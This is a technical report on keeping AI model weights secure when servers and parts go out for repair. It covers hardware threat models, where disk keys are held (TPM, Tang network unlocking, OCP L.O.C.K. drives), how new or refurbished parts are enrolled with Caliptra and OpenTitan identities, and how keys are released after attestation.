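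SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that the company housing the running hardware won't attack it physically, but that technicians who handle it while it is switched off might. This makes sense for a cloud customer whose provider has a reputation to lose, and a technician can get little from an encrypted drive or an unpowered memory module. But during a repair, such a technician works inside the server while it is off, and the site then switches it on with whatever that person left there. From then on, the threat model assumes that nobody is attacking the hardware.

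NVIDIA's confidential computing has a similar gap, since its *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, has a more detailed threat model. It includes attackers who watch the link between processor and accelerator, install different firmware on the accelerator, or take it out and put it back, all of which could happen during a repair. It excludes attackers who open the chip's package to reach the memory inside, because this would take great skill and probably destroy the chip. That assumption is reasonable for a technician or a curious customer, but less reasonable for a state.

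According to the same study, NVIDIA's protection depends on the main processor's. The protected virtual machine holds the model before it goes to the accelerator and has full rights to configure the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into that virtual machine undermines both protections. TEE.fail and the Milan attack therefore matter even to an owner whose weights spend nearly all their time in accelerator memory. The researchers tested with only one H100 at a time because their system didn't yet support more in this mode, so their experiments don't cover the traffic between the eight accelerators on a board.

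Defenders of the exclusion can reply that guarded sites make physical attacks much harder. Sakurai, who works for another confidential computing company, argues that interposers are useless to people who can't get near the machine, so key services should check which organisation manages it. Intel advises users to check a platform's physical protection. This is a good answer to the threat from outsiders, and it explains why attacks that cost under $1,000 haven't made confidential computing in large data centres worthless.

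Sakurai's threat model excludes anyone who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or through tampering in the supply chain, and makes the organisation responsible for preventing both. This exclusion is much less convincing for repairs, because a repair technician has permission to be there and a part at a depot is no longer at the guarded site. Sakurai also recommends withdrawing a machine's certificate when the owner sells or retires it. An owner should do the same when sending a machine away for repair, because otherwise it still counts as guarded while strangers have access to it.

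### Matching defences to cases

Few owners need to plan equally for all six cases. A developer with its own data centre deals with technicians and depots every week, and at RAND's SL3 it also has to plan for insiders. Theft of single parts matters everywhere, but especially for vehicles and other devices in the field. A developer that sends models to customers' premises has to plan for attacks by the customer, whatever the contract says, because the customer has more time and access than anyone except a state. Interception by a state becomes a reasonable concern at SL4 and SL5, for models that a government would spend heavily to obtain.

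The defences below are minimums, and each row assumes that the owner has already encrypted the drives.

| Case | Minimum defence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted technician | The escort confirms that the power is off, counts parts in and out, and inspects the memory slots. The server must pass attestation again before it receives keys. | Alterations that neither an escort nor attestation can detect |
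| Dishonest insider | Different people administer servers and open them. Opening one takes two people, and nobody can export a wrapping key alone. | Two insiders who work together |
| Vendor's repair depot | The owner keeps the drives, strikes the part off the list of approved hardware before shipping it, and treats it as new if it returns. | Secrets in fuses, and hidden changes to a returned part |
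| Thief with one part | No part holds both the encrypted model and a usable key. The owner strikes missing parts off the approved list. | The encrypted model, if its wrapping key leaks later |
| Customer who owns the machine | Each site has its own keys, and the developer can stop releasing them. Valuable models also need a tamper-responsive enclosure, or stay off the site. | The weights whenever the machine runs, if the customer is skilled and patient |
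| State intercepting shipments | The owner controls transport, inspects hardware on arrival and gives it no secrets until it passes. For the most valuable models, nothing that leaves the site returns to service. | Changes inside a chip that inspection can't find |

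## Arranging keys so that a removed part is useless

Since drives keep their contents for years, no removable part should hold both the encrypted model and a usable key. The four common places to keep the key differ in what else a thief has to steal and in which repairs lock the owner out.

"The key" here can mean the wrapping key for the model file or the key that encrypts a whole drive. Most owners should use both, because drive encryption also protects the logs, passwords and decrypted copies that software leaves on the drive.

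An ordinary self-encrypting drive generates its own keys and stores them in its own permanent memory, usually behind a password (Hibbard, 2023, *How to use an Encryption Key per I/O*). Any server that has the password can read the drive, so replacing a motherboard causes no trouble. But a thief who takes the drive gets both the data and the key, protected only by the drive's design. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), of Google and Microsoft, warn that attackers can extract secrets from badly designed drives through debugging ports or by disturbing the chip with electrical glitches, and they call repairing such flaws after deployment "herculean".

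Sealing the key to the server's TPM or processor makes the drive useless on its own, but it doesn't protect the data if someone steals the whole server. Red Hat's *Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)*, a guide for administrators, points out that a stolen server decrypts its own disks when the thief switches it on, and the thief can then intercept the data.

To protect against that as well, the owner can keep the key on a remote service that releases it at each start, or split the key between the device and the service. Both options make the server depend on the network.

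| Where the key is | Thief with the drive | Thief with the whole server, switched off | New motherboard | Network down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drive | Data and key, behind the drive's own protection | The same, plus any password the server stores | No effect | No effect |
| Sealed to the TPM or processor | Ciphertext | A machine that unlocks itself | Owner locked out without a recovery key | No effect |
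| Released over the network | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, unless the thief can reach the service | No effect, if the service accepts the repaired machine | Server can't restart |
| Split between device and service | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, unless the thief can reach the service | Lockout if the TPM holds the local share; no effect if the drive does | Server can't restart |

### How a repair locks the owner out

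A TPM can refuse to unlock a disk even when every original part is still in the server. As the server starts, each piece of startup code calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The TPM combines these fingerprints in a register R. With three pieces of code, whose fingerprints are m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register goes through these values:

- R₁ = H(0, m₁)
- R₂ = H(R₁, m₂)
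- R₃ = H(R₂, m₃)

The owner seals the disk key to the final value, R₃. A firmware update that changes m₁ also changes R₃, so the TPM withholds the key. Malicious firmware would change R₃ too, and the TPM can't distinguish it from a legitimate update. A new network card can also cause the TPM to withhold the key, depending on which registers the owner chose, because the card has its own startup code.

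A new motherboard usually comes with a new TPM, so installing identical firmware doesn't help. If the TPM is a plug-in module, the technician can move the old one across, but the new board must still produce the same R₃, and it may have a different firmware version.

When the change is planned, the owner can seal the key to the expected new value in advance or suspend the protection for one restart. Microsoft's BitLocker suspends protection by leaving an unprotected key on the disk, so anyone who removes the drive during the suspension can read it. NVIDIA instructs owners to turn off drive encryption before replacing a TPM, which leaves the drive readable in the same way for longer.

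After an unplanned change, the owner needs a recovery key, a spare key that unlocks the disk in any computer with any firmware. Someone who copies a fleet's database of recovery keys can read every drive that has left the fleet or leaves it later. A technician who types a recovery key at the console also has a copy of it.

Changing the recovery key afterwards only partly solves this, because it re-wraps the disk's master key without changing it. Linux disk encryption keeps the wrapped copies of the master key in a small header at the start of the disk, and a technician who saved the old header and passphrase can still decrypt the disk years later. Re-encrypting the whole disk with a new master key prevents this, and Red Hat recommends doing so, where possible, when the old one has been exposed.

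Drives that hold only a local copy of a model don't need recovery keys, because the owner can download the encrypted file again. Downloading one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, a more likely speed at a customer's site. Red Hat describes reinstalling a machine as slow but easy to automate and test. A recovery key is worth the risk mainly when the drive holds the only copy of something.

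### Unlocking a disk over the network

The simplest remote design is key escrow, in which a server stores every disk's key and sends it on request. Anyone who breaks into that server gets all the keys. The open-source programs Clevis and Tang avoid this. Clevis runs on the machine with the encrypted disk, and Tang runs on a server elsewhere in the network. The documentation in latchset's *Tang* describes the method they use, called the McCallum-Relyea exchange.

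The exchange uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added and subtracted like numbers. G is a fixed public point, and sG means G added to itself s times. Calculating sG from s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from sG on today's computers.

To set up the disk:

1. The server picks a secret number s and publishes S = sG.
2. The client picks a secret number c and calculates C = cG and K = cS.
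3. The client uses K to encrypt the disk's passphrase, stores C, and deletes c and K.

Since cS = c(sG) = s(cG), K also equals sC. With c gone, calculating K takes both C, which is on the disk, and s, which is on the server.

At the next start, the client could simply send C and get K = sC back. But then the server and anyone listening on the network would see K. The client prevents this by adding a random point, which works as a disguise:

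1. The client picks a new random number e and sends X = C + eG.
2. The server returns Y = sX.
3. The client calculates K = Y − eS.

This gives the right answer because Y = s(C + eG) = sC + e(sG) = K + eS.

This example uses ordinary numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Let G = 7, s = 5 and c = 9. Then S = 35, C = 63 and K = 5 × 63 = 315, which leaves 12. To recover K, the client picks e = 4 and sends X = 63 + 28 = 91. The server returns 5 × 91 = 455, which leaves 51. The client computes eS = 4 × 35 = 140, which leaves 39, and subtracts 39 from 51 to get 12. The real system uses a curve because with ordinary numbers anyone could find s by division.

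The server never obtains K, because it would need C to calculate it. It receives only X, and since e is random, X is equally likely to be any point and reveals nothing about C. A listener also sees Y, but would need eS to calculate K from it. The client picks a new e each time, so the server can't tell whether two requests come from the same machine. Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* concludes that the connection needs no encryption.

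A drive that leaves the network contains C, S and the encrypted data. A thief who has the drive can't calculate K without s, which never leaves the server. If the owner later replaces s and destroys every copy of the old one, including backups, the stolen drive stays locked even if the thief then breaks into the server. A thief with a large quantum computer could still unlock the drive by calculating s from S.

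A more immediate weakness is that Tang does not authenticate the machines that contact it. Red Hat warns that a machine with access to the Tang servers can decrypt any disk bound to them. A dishonest technician could therefore put a removed drive into another server in the same building and unlock it there. Red Hat suggests firewalls that block guest networks and unguarded network sockets from reaching Tang, and a central log that would show requests outside normal restarts and maintenance. Clevis can require the machine's own TPM as well as a Tang server, but replacing the motherboard then locks the owner out again. A key service that checks attestation before releasing a key is better suited to model weights.

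### Splitting the key inside the drive

OCP L.O.C.K. puts the local share of the key in the drive instead of the motherboard. The Open Compute Project published this specification for self-encrypting drives in data centres (OCP, 2025). According to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. L.O.C.K. extends Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers build into their chips. Cloud providers currently destroy most old drives because they don't trust the drives' own erase functions, and L.O.C.K. is meant to make that unnecessary. It is also useful for repairs, because a thief can't read a drive that is safe to resell.

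L.O.C.K.'s threat model is much harsher than those of the confidential computing products, which leave out physical attack. It covers attackers as capable as a state, who can intercept a drive on its way to the data centre or steal it later, take it apart and run their own firmware on it. They may have the vendor's firmware signing keys and all the design documents. They can use electrical glitches to disrupt the drive's processors, and steal its debugging logs before they steal the drive. L.O.C.K. is meant to protect the stored data, but not from a server that has already unlocked the drive.

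The design adds a separate key block to the drive's chip. The media key encrypts the data on the drive, and only this block can read the key and load it into the encryption engine. The drive's main firmware can command the block to load a key but can't read the key.

Four kinds of key determine whether the block can produce the media key:

- **Hard epoch key.** The block derives this each time the power comes on, from a random 256-bit seed in fuses and a device secret built into the chip.
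- **Soft epoch key.** The drive's firmware generates this at random and keeps it in flash memory.
- **Data protection key.** This belongs to whoever owns the data. Under the older drive standards, a user's PIN can protect it.
- **Multi-party keys.** Each of these represents another party who must agree before anyone can read the data. The drive stores it in encrypted form, and the party holds the access key that opens it.

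The block combines them with a one-way function, KDF, whose output changes completely if any input changes:

- epoch key = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)
- lock for each multi-party key = KDF(epoch key, that party's access key)
- media secret = KDF(epoch key, data protection key, multi-party keys)

The media secret then either encrypts a randomly generated media key, which the drive stores encrypted, or serves as the input from which the key block calculates the media key each time. A randomly generated key gets a second layer of encryption under a key that exists only in the chip's hardware, so even corrupted firmware inside the key block can't decrypt a stored media key and read the result.

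The multi-party keys make remote release possible. The drive's key block creates a new key pair each time the drive gets power. As with key release to a TEE, the remote service checks the drive's certificate and encrypts its own access key to the new public key, so the server in between can't read it. A technician who records the message can't reuse it after the drive loses power, because the private key is gone. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) standardises the commands a server uses for this. Every party bound to a media key must give access before the drive will use it. The standard's example is a cloud provider and its tenant, but a model's developer and the customer who owns the server could use the same arrangement.

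This design copes well with repairs because nothing in it depends on the motherboard or its TPM. A technician can replace the rest of the server, and the remote service can then unlock the drive as before. If the drive's own chip fails, even the vendor's depot can't recover the data. Owners have to turn the remote part on, because L.O.C.K. also allows a media key with no multi-party keys, for compatibility with older systems. Without those keys, a thief needs only the drive and whatever protects the data protection key, such as a PIN stored on the same server.

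Each key makes a different amount of data unreadable when the owner destroys it:

| What the owner destroys | What becomes unreadable | What happens to the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Soft epoch key, in flash | Everything on the drive | Usable again with a new soft epoch key |
| Hard epoch seed, in fuses | Everything, even for a laboratory that can recover erased flash | Usable again while unused fuse slots remain |
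| Device secret | Everything | Also loses its identity, which depends on the same secret |
| Data protection key | Data whose media keys depend on it | Stays in use for other data |
| A multi-party key, or every copy of its access key | Data whose media keys depend on it | Stays in use for other data |
| Media key in the encryption engine, when the power goes off | Nothing permanently; the block can load it again | No change |

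A drive can perform only a limited number of hard erasures, because blown fuses can't be reset. Each seed occupies one slot, and the drive destroys the seed by blowing every fuse in that slot. The drive maker provides between 4 and 16 slots, and each allows one hard erasure over the drive's life. An owner who performs a hard erasure before every trip to a depot could send a drive with 4 slots away four times.

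After the last erasure, the drive can't load media keys unless someone blows one more fuse. This permanently puts the drive into a mode that uses a seed of all zeros. An earlier text of the specification from OCP (2025) describes the hard epoch key in this mode as "unerasable". The owner can still destroy the soft epoch key, but that key is stored in flash. The drive can report how many erasures remain, so the inventory should include this number. Server makers also need standard commands for triggering an erasure. Trusted Computing Group (2025) announced work on fuse-based erasure in April 2025, and Epoch Key Purge, another part of its *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), followed in August 2026.

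OCP lists several things that L.O.C.K. does not attempt. It doesn't stop someone with physical access from making the drive unusable, which is tolerable if the model is also stored elsewhere but serious if the drive holds the only copy. It leaves the drive's firmware to decide who may change the protection keys or order an erasure, so a bug there could destroy data, though it shouldn't reveal any. The firmware must also enforce the recommended limit of 2⁴⁴ 16-byte blocks, or about 281 terabytes, encrypted with one media key. L.O.C.K. also doesn't cover security certification for drives that receive keys from outside. When OCP published the specification, nobody had yet written the key block's firmware, so the design was still untested in working products.

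### Keys that the host supplies

Key Per I/O, another standard for encrypted drives, has the server manage the media keys. Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per I/O Security Subsystem Class (SSC) Specification FAQ* (2024) explains that the server sends the keys each time the drive gets power, and the drive holds them only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This memory typically has room for a few hundred to a few thousand keys. Each read or write command names the key to use, so several customers can share a drive without sharing a key.

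Pulling out such a drive cuts its power, which erases the media keys from it. The drive usually still holds the keys that protect media keys on their way into it. A thief who extracted one of those would also need a recording of an encrypted media key, which an insider who controlled the server before the drive was removed might be able to get.

A stolen drive is useless to a thief if the server fetches the media keys from a remote service and keeps them only in working memory. If the server instead saves the keys on its boot drive, a technician who removes both drives has the keys and the encrypted data. Repairs can also cause data loss. Hibbard notes that resetting the feature makes the stored data irretrievable, even if the server later sends the same keys.

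An owner can combine Key Per I/O with L.O.C.K. The drive then uses the server's key as the data protection key and mixes it with the epoch keys. Destroying an epoch key erases the data even if a forgotten copy of the server's key remains in a backup. But a requirement in Common Criteria, a widely used security certification scheme, doesn't allow a drive to alter supplied keys this way. A manufacturer that wants certification under this requirement may therefore have to leave Key Per I/O out of a L.O.C.K. drive.

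### The crypto ignition key

Military equipment has long split keys between a device and something a person carries. The STU-III, a secure telephone that the US National Security Agency introduced in the 1980s, needed a crypto ignition key, a small plastic key containing a memory chip. The telephone stored its secret key in encrypted form, and the plastic key held the value needed to decrypt it. Without the plastic key, the telephone could make only ordinary calls. Users removed the plastic key before they left the telephone unattended or let anyone else handle it. If they lost the plastic key, they could make the telephone reject it.

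An AI server could use a similar token, which the site's security officer would remove before the technician arrives and put back after the repair. The token needs no network, and the officer can see at a glance whether it is in place. But it only protects a server that is off, since a running server already has the decrypted key in memory. It also fails if someone ships it in the same box as the server, and a large fleet would need an officer to visit a server after every power cut.

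### When the key service is unavailable

When keys are released remotely, a machine can't restart while the key service is down. In Red Hat's system, a machine that can't reach enough Tang servers keeps trying, and doesn't start until it reaches them. Machines that are already running keep running.

A short outage of the key service does little harm on an ordinary day. At the failure rate Meta reported, 1,000 servers have 2.3 interruptions a day. If each one leads to one restart, a four-hour outage delays an average of 0.4 restarts. A power cut is much worse, because all 1,000 servers need their keys at once and the key service may have lost power too. If the key service runs on the machines it unlocks, none of them can start. Red Hat advises against that arrangement and recommends backup power and a second network connection for Tang.

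**Caching** keeps a released key near the machine for the next restart. The safest place is memory that survives a software restart but not a loss of power. L.O.C.K. could work this way. After the remote party has unlocked a multi-party key, the drive keeps it encrypted under a temporary key, which OCP specifies must survive a warm reset but disappear when the power goes off. A technician normally cuts the power before opening a server, so the cache is empty by the time anyone can remove a part. A power failure also empties the cache, and that is when the owner needs it most. A cache sealed to the TPM would survive a power failure, but a stolen server could unlock itself again. An expiry date on the cached key helps only if the thief can't turn back the server's clock.

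**A quorum** splits the key among several services so that any large enough group of them can release it. Clevis does this with Shamir's secret sharing. To require three servers out of five, it makes the key K the constant term of a curve, f(x) = K + ax + bx², with a and b chosen at random. It then encrypts five points on the curve so that each needs a different Tang server to decrypt it. Any three points determine the curve and therefore K, while two reveal nothing about K.

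If each server is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the choices compare as follows:

| Servers needed | Chance that a restart fails | Servers a thief with the disk must break into |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 in 100 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |

Three of five is the best choice here for valuable weights, because it makes the thief's task harder and still leaves restarts very reliable. However, server failures are not independent. One bad network change can cut off all five, so the servers should be in different places and preferably under different administrators. They should also have different keys. McCallum warns in *tang*, the program's manual page, that sharing one key among servers increases the risk that it leaks. The owner will have more work when adding a machine or changing keys, because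 every server must then be reachable.

**Offline release** is the last resort. Before planned network work, an administrator can give an on-site technician a passphrase and replace it afterwards, but the old passphrase still works with an old copy of the header. For unexpected network failures, Red Hat describes a slower method. The technician copies the disk's header and sends it to a colleague who can reach Tang, and the colleague sends back the passphrase for that one disk. The technician never gets access to the Tang network. Taking the Tang server's key to the site would also work, but Red Hat treats this as a breach, after which the owner must change the keys on every machine.

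Red Hat also mentions, as an extreme measure for the owner, moving a running server on battery power to a place with a network connection. A thief could do the same to keep a stolen server unlocked.

Red Hat can accept strict rules for offline starts because a data centre server is nearly useless without a network, even when it runs. A vehicle has to start anywhere, with or without a network. It can hold a key sealed to its own processor, which protects the data on a removed drive but not in a stolen vehicle. The alternative is a token that the driver carries and has to remember not to leave with the mechanic.

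## Admitting a new or repaired machine and releasing keys to it

A repaired server needs the same data key as before, but it may now contain a part that the owner has never seen. Before releasing the key, the owner has to establish what the part is, tie it to the machine, and check that the whole machine is in an approved state. The steps go in this order:

1. Receive the part and inspect it.
2. Check the vendor's certificate for the part's identity.
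3. Add a secret of the owner's own, if the part has room for one.
4. Issue the owner's certificate for the resulting identity.
5. Record the part against the machine it goes into.
6. Check the attestation reports of the complete machine.
7. Release the data key.

By the earlier estimate, 1,000 servers need 91 to 455 parts that could hold weights or keys replaced each year, or roughly two to nine a week. People can inspect that many parts by hand, but software should handle the certificates and records, because one wrong entry can lock out a good server or admit a bad one.

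### Inspecting the hardware

Apple inspects every server before activating it in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's 2024 description, it takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, then seals the server and arms a tamper switch. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server again and compare records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them. Apple waits until the server passes these checks to issue a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave, the root of trust in Apple's chips. Users' devices send no data to a server without a valid certificate, so a server that skips the inspection can't process their requests.

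Images of this kind should show an extra circuit board in a memory slot, which attestation could miss, but they won't show a change inside a chip. Apple has an advantage over most owners because it designs the servers and knows what they should look like. An owner who buys servers can photograph each board before its first use and compare it with the photographs after every repair. For a replacement part, the owner needs reference images from the vendor or a trusted sample of the same revision. Opening a server breaks its seal, so the owner has to repeat the inspection before closing it.

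### The factory secret and the owner's secret

Inspection can't distinguish two chips of the same model, so a part also needs a private key that identifies it. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that L.O.C.K. extends, lets the owner contribute to that key. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, first intended it for chips that handle users' data, such as processors, accelerators and network cards. Version 2.0, from July 2025, also covers management controllers, memory modules and power supplies.

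The manufacturer gives each chip a factory secret, U, and stores it in fuses in scrambled form. Only the Caliptra hardware can unscramble it, when the chip powers up. After the part arrives, the owner instructs it to burn random bits into a separate set of fuses. These bits are the field entropy, E. The chip then has two identity keys, which in simplified form are:

- factory identity (IDevID) = KEYPAIR(U)
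- local identity (LDevID) = KEYPAIR(U, E)

KEYPAIR is a one-way calculation that turns its inputs into a private key and the matching public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the factory identity, and the chip uses the factory identity to sign a certificate for the local identity. The owner can trace these signatures back to the manufacturer.

Suppose someone at the supplier copied U before the chip shipped. The thief can calculate the factory identity and impersonate the chip wherever that identity is enough. But the thief can't calculate the local identity without E, which didn't exist when the chip left the factory. If the owner records the local identity on arrival and then accepts no other, U alone isn't enough to get keys from the owner's key service.

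The thief can still use the factory identity to put a valid signature on a certificate for an invented local identity. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to trust the factory identity's signature on any other local identity unless the device goes through admission again. The owner must also prevent anyone from intercepting the admission exchange over a network and substituting a forged identity, for example by connecting the part by cable to an isolated enrolment computer in a guarded room.

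Field entropy is limited to 256 bits, according to CHIPS Alliance's developer documentation. The 2.0 specification gives the same total but describes it as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another. The slot size matters if the owner fills one slot at a time, because a thief who has U can test guesses at E against the public half of the local identity without touching the device. Guessing the contents of one 16-byte slot is infeasible, but one 8-byte slot has only 2⁶⁴ possible values, which a state might be able to search.

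Repairs are still a reason to keep a slot empty. CHIPS Alliance warns that field entropy doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the part is away for repair. That person has both U and E. If a slot is still empty when the part comes back, the owner can fill it and register a new local identity, which the person who read the fuses can't calculate. With two 16-byte slots, an owner can do this once.

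Caliptra also helps the owner notice a part that comes back in the wrong state. It derives another key from the local identity's secret, the firmware and the chip's security settings, and the certificate for that key shows whether debugging access is open. If a depot unlocks a chip to test it and forgets to relock it, the chip has a different key and a certificate marked for debugging, so the key service can refuse it.

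The vendor's certificate is only as reliable as the factory's procedures. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker in the supply chain who replaces a chip's certificate request with their own to get the vendor's signature on a key that isn't in the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, from another open-source root-of-trust project, describes a different option, in which the maker may let each chip sign its own certificate. The maker then publishes a registry of genuine devices and can remove a single chip from it.

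### The owner's certificate

After recording the local identity, the owner can certify it with their own root key. A device identity specification from the Open Compute Project gives two reasons to do so. First, the key service has to check only one root key, even when a fleet contains parts from many vendors. Second, if a vendor's signing system is compromised later, the certificates the owner has already issued remain sound, because the owner relied on the vendor only when issuing them.

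A device normally asks for a certificate by sending its public key in a request, which it signs with the matching private key. The signature proves that the sender has the private key but not that the key is inside the device, so a technician's laptop could send an equally valid request. The specification fixes this by putting the request in a signed envelope:

1. The owner's system sends a random 32-byte number and names the key it wants to certify.
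2. The device packs together that number, the request, and a list of what the key depends on, such as the owner's fuses or the firmware.
3. The device signs the package with an attestation key whose certificates lead back to the vendor.
4. The owner's system checks the signature, the number and the list, and then issues the certificate.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old envelope. Some devices, including those with Caliptra, don't produce an ordinary request for their local identity, so the specification accepts a request with zeros in place of the signature. In that case the envelope is the only evidence that the key belongs to the device. A thief who has U can forge the envelope too, because the attestation key's certificate chain includes the factory identity, so the isolated connection is still necessary. The specification is also unfinished, and its sections on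 confidential computing and on how a device lists its keys are blank.

Its most useful warning for repairs is that a certificate that has stopped working can become valid again. An owner may choose to certify a key that depends on the firmware, so that the certificate also covers the firmware version. When an update changes the firmware, the chip derives a new key and the old certificate no longer matches, which the Open Compute Project calls deactivation. The certificate has not expired, however, so if someone reinstalls the old firmware, the chip derives the old key again and the certificate is valid once more.

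A repair depot can choose which firmware a part runs, and if it installs a version with a known flaw, the part may come back with an old certificate that the owner has forgotten but that is still valid. To prevent this, the owner has to revoke the old certificate separately. New field entropy is harder to undo than a firmware change because nobody can restore a blown fuse. But a thief who read the fuses before the change can still calculate the old local identity on another computer, so the owner should revoke the certificate for that identity too.

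### Refurbished parts

A replacement part may have had a previous owner. CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect second-hand buyers to find free slots for field entropy. The chip's identity still works when the slots are full, but buyers need another way to make sure the previous owner no longer controls the part.

In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the old owner gives up the chip before the new one takes it:

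1. The old owner wipes their secrets and sends a signed command that unlocks the chip.
2. The new owner creates a set of keys and passes the public halves to the old owner or the chip maker, who signs them.
3. The chip checks that signature, erases the old owner's storage, generates a new random secret and stores the new owner's keys.
4. The chip restarts with software that the new owner has signed. If this works, it disables the old owner's keys.

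The new secret gives the chip a new owner identity. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* specifies that this identity stays the same as long as that owner has the chip, so a change between two repairs is a sign that someone transferred ownership.

OpenTitan's chip maker can approve a new owner but can't unlock a chip that still has an owner. If a part fails so badly that its owner can't send the unlock command, nobody can reassign it. Hillier and Zhang, writing for NVIDIA in an Open Compute Project specification, let the vendor override the owner's lock. The owner installs a key that firmware signatures must match, and can lock that key in place with a second one. The vendor can use a special key to remove both during a repair, even without the owner's consent. Vendors may let owners disable this override, but if an owner does so and then loses the unlocking key, the vendor can't repair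 the part.

For most accelerators, the override is a reasonable tradeoff for repairability. The keys it removes only control which firmware the part runs, and removing them reveals no weights. An attacker who obtained the vendor's override key could install their own firmware on a part that accepts that key, but the part would then lack the owner's key. The specification recommends including the owner's keys in attestation reports, so the key service can detect that the key is missing.

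Transferring ownership resets the device's minimum firmware version to the vendor's default, so a refurbished part may run old firmware that its previous owner had blocked. The new owner should set the minimum again before using the part. The new owner should also check what must be signed to unlock the device, and can choose a fresh random number, the device's own identifier or a fixed value. A fixed value is easiest to manage, but anyone who copies one signature could then unlock every device with the same value and key.

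### Three repairs

Replacing a part changes some of the machine's identities but not others. It matters which ones change, because approving too few leaves a good server locked out, and re-approving all of them after each repair may lead the owner to stop checking closely.

When a technician replaces the board that carries a server's eight accelerators, the main processors keep their identities, but the key service has no record of the new accelerators. The owner checks NVIDIA's certificates for them, compares their firmware with the approved versions, removes the old eight from the approved list and records the new ones as belonging to this server. If the switches that connect the accelerators also attest, the owner must do the same for them. An owner who replaces whole boards for single faults may have to enrol up to 2,120 accelerators a year per 1,000 servers.

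No sealed model leaves with the old board, because the server loads the weights afresh from the encrypted file. The TPM may still withhold the disk key, as it might with a new network card. Recording accelerators and processors together also helps against an attack in which Chuang and colleagues presented the report of a genuine accelerator in a different computer, because the key service can refuse any combination that isn't on record. The service still can't verify that the recorded accelerator is physically in the server, so someone who controls that accelerator could relay its reports.

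Replacing one of a server's two Intel processors is more complicated because Intel treats the pair as a single platform. When the server first starts with Intel's protection enabled, the two processors establish shared platform keys, and the startup firmware stores encrypted copies of them in flash. The server then registers with Intel, which issues certificates for the platform.

After replacing a processor, the owner can ask Intel, under its registration rules, to add the new one to the existing platform. If Intel approves, the platform keeps its keys, and programs can still read the data they sealed before the repair. This works only if Intel allows the platform to add processors. One field in the platform's certificate shows whether it does, and another shows whether Intel kept a copy of the platform's keys, so the owner can check both before anything fails.

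Otherwise the owner performs what Intel calls an SGX factory reset. The processors create new platform keys, the server registers as a new platform, and everything sealed under the old keys is lost. The loss matters little if the sealed data is only a cached copy of the data key, because the server can request the key again. If the removed processor is leaving the site, the reset is the more cautious choice even when Intel would approve an addition, because that processor never had access to the new keys.

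A management board does no calculations on the model, but it can often install firmware on everything else in the machine. A replacement board has its own identity, accounts and passwords. Some servers also put the TPM on this board, so replacing the board locks the owner out of the disks, as a new motherboard would.

The new board can also interfere with parts the technician didn't replace. Hillier and Zhang's design has a mode in which a device loses its owner's key whenever the power goes off, then accepts the first key it receives. The technician cuts the power to change the board, so those devices restart without an owner, and the new management controller can supply a key before anyone else does. Devices with a locked owner key don't have this weakness. For the others, the owner should first inspect the new controller's firmware, then use attestation to check that each device has the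 right key.

| Repair | Identities that change | Sealed data lost | What the owner must approve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with eight accelerators | All eight accelerators, and any switches that attest | None on the board; the TPM may withhold the disk key | Vendor certificates, firmware, and the record tying them to the server |
| One of two Intel processors, added to the existing platform | The new processor; the platform stays the same | None | Intel's approval, and the server's record |
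| One of two Intel processors, after a factory reset | The whole platform | Everything sealed under the platform keys | Registration with Intel, and the owner's certificate for the platform |
| Management board | The controller, and the TPM if it is on the board | Disk keys sealed to that TPM | Controller firmware, accounts, and the owner keys on other devices |

### Releasing the data key

Once the records are up to date, the key service decides whether to release the data key. If the machine is on a customer's premises, two companies have to agree on the conditions for release. NVIDIA suggests that they agree on approved software builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the attestation evidence they require, so that neither has to show the other all its source code.

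OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a format for such agreements in September 2026, called the Weight Custody Manifest. As its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved versions of the serving software and the hardware evidence required. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. A release then works like this:

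1. The key service stores the identity of the agreed manifest in advance. An attacker therefore can't bring along a different manifest with valid signatures.
2. The protected program on the server asks for a challenge, and the key service sends a random value that works only once.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair. It obtains a report from the processor, and from the accelerator if the manifest requires one.
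4. The reports tie together the challenge, the public key and a measurement of the program, which is a fingerprint of its code.
5. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, whether the reports are fresh, whether anyone has revoked the hardware or software, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key to the temporary public key.
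7. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

Renewal helps with repairs because a server that technicians take offline loses its permission even if nobody remembers to withdraw it. But the format can only require the program to wipe the key. Siddique notes that a change of state in the Python code doesn't prove that the key is gone from a real server's memory.

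In Siddique's small public example, the key service released a placeholder key when it received the approved measurement. When the measurement was changed, the service refused and gave the reason. The accompanying 91 tests cover manifest signatures, decisions to release a key, custody while the program runs, and models derived from other models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the tests are divided into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests.

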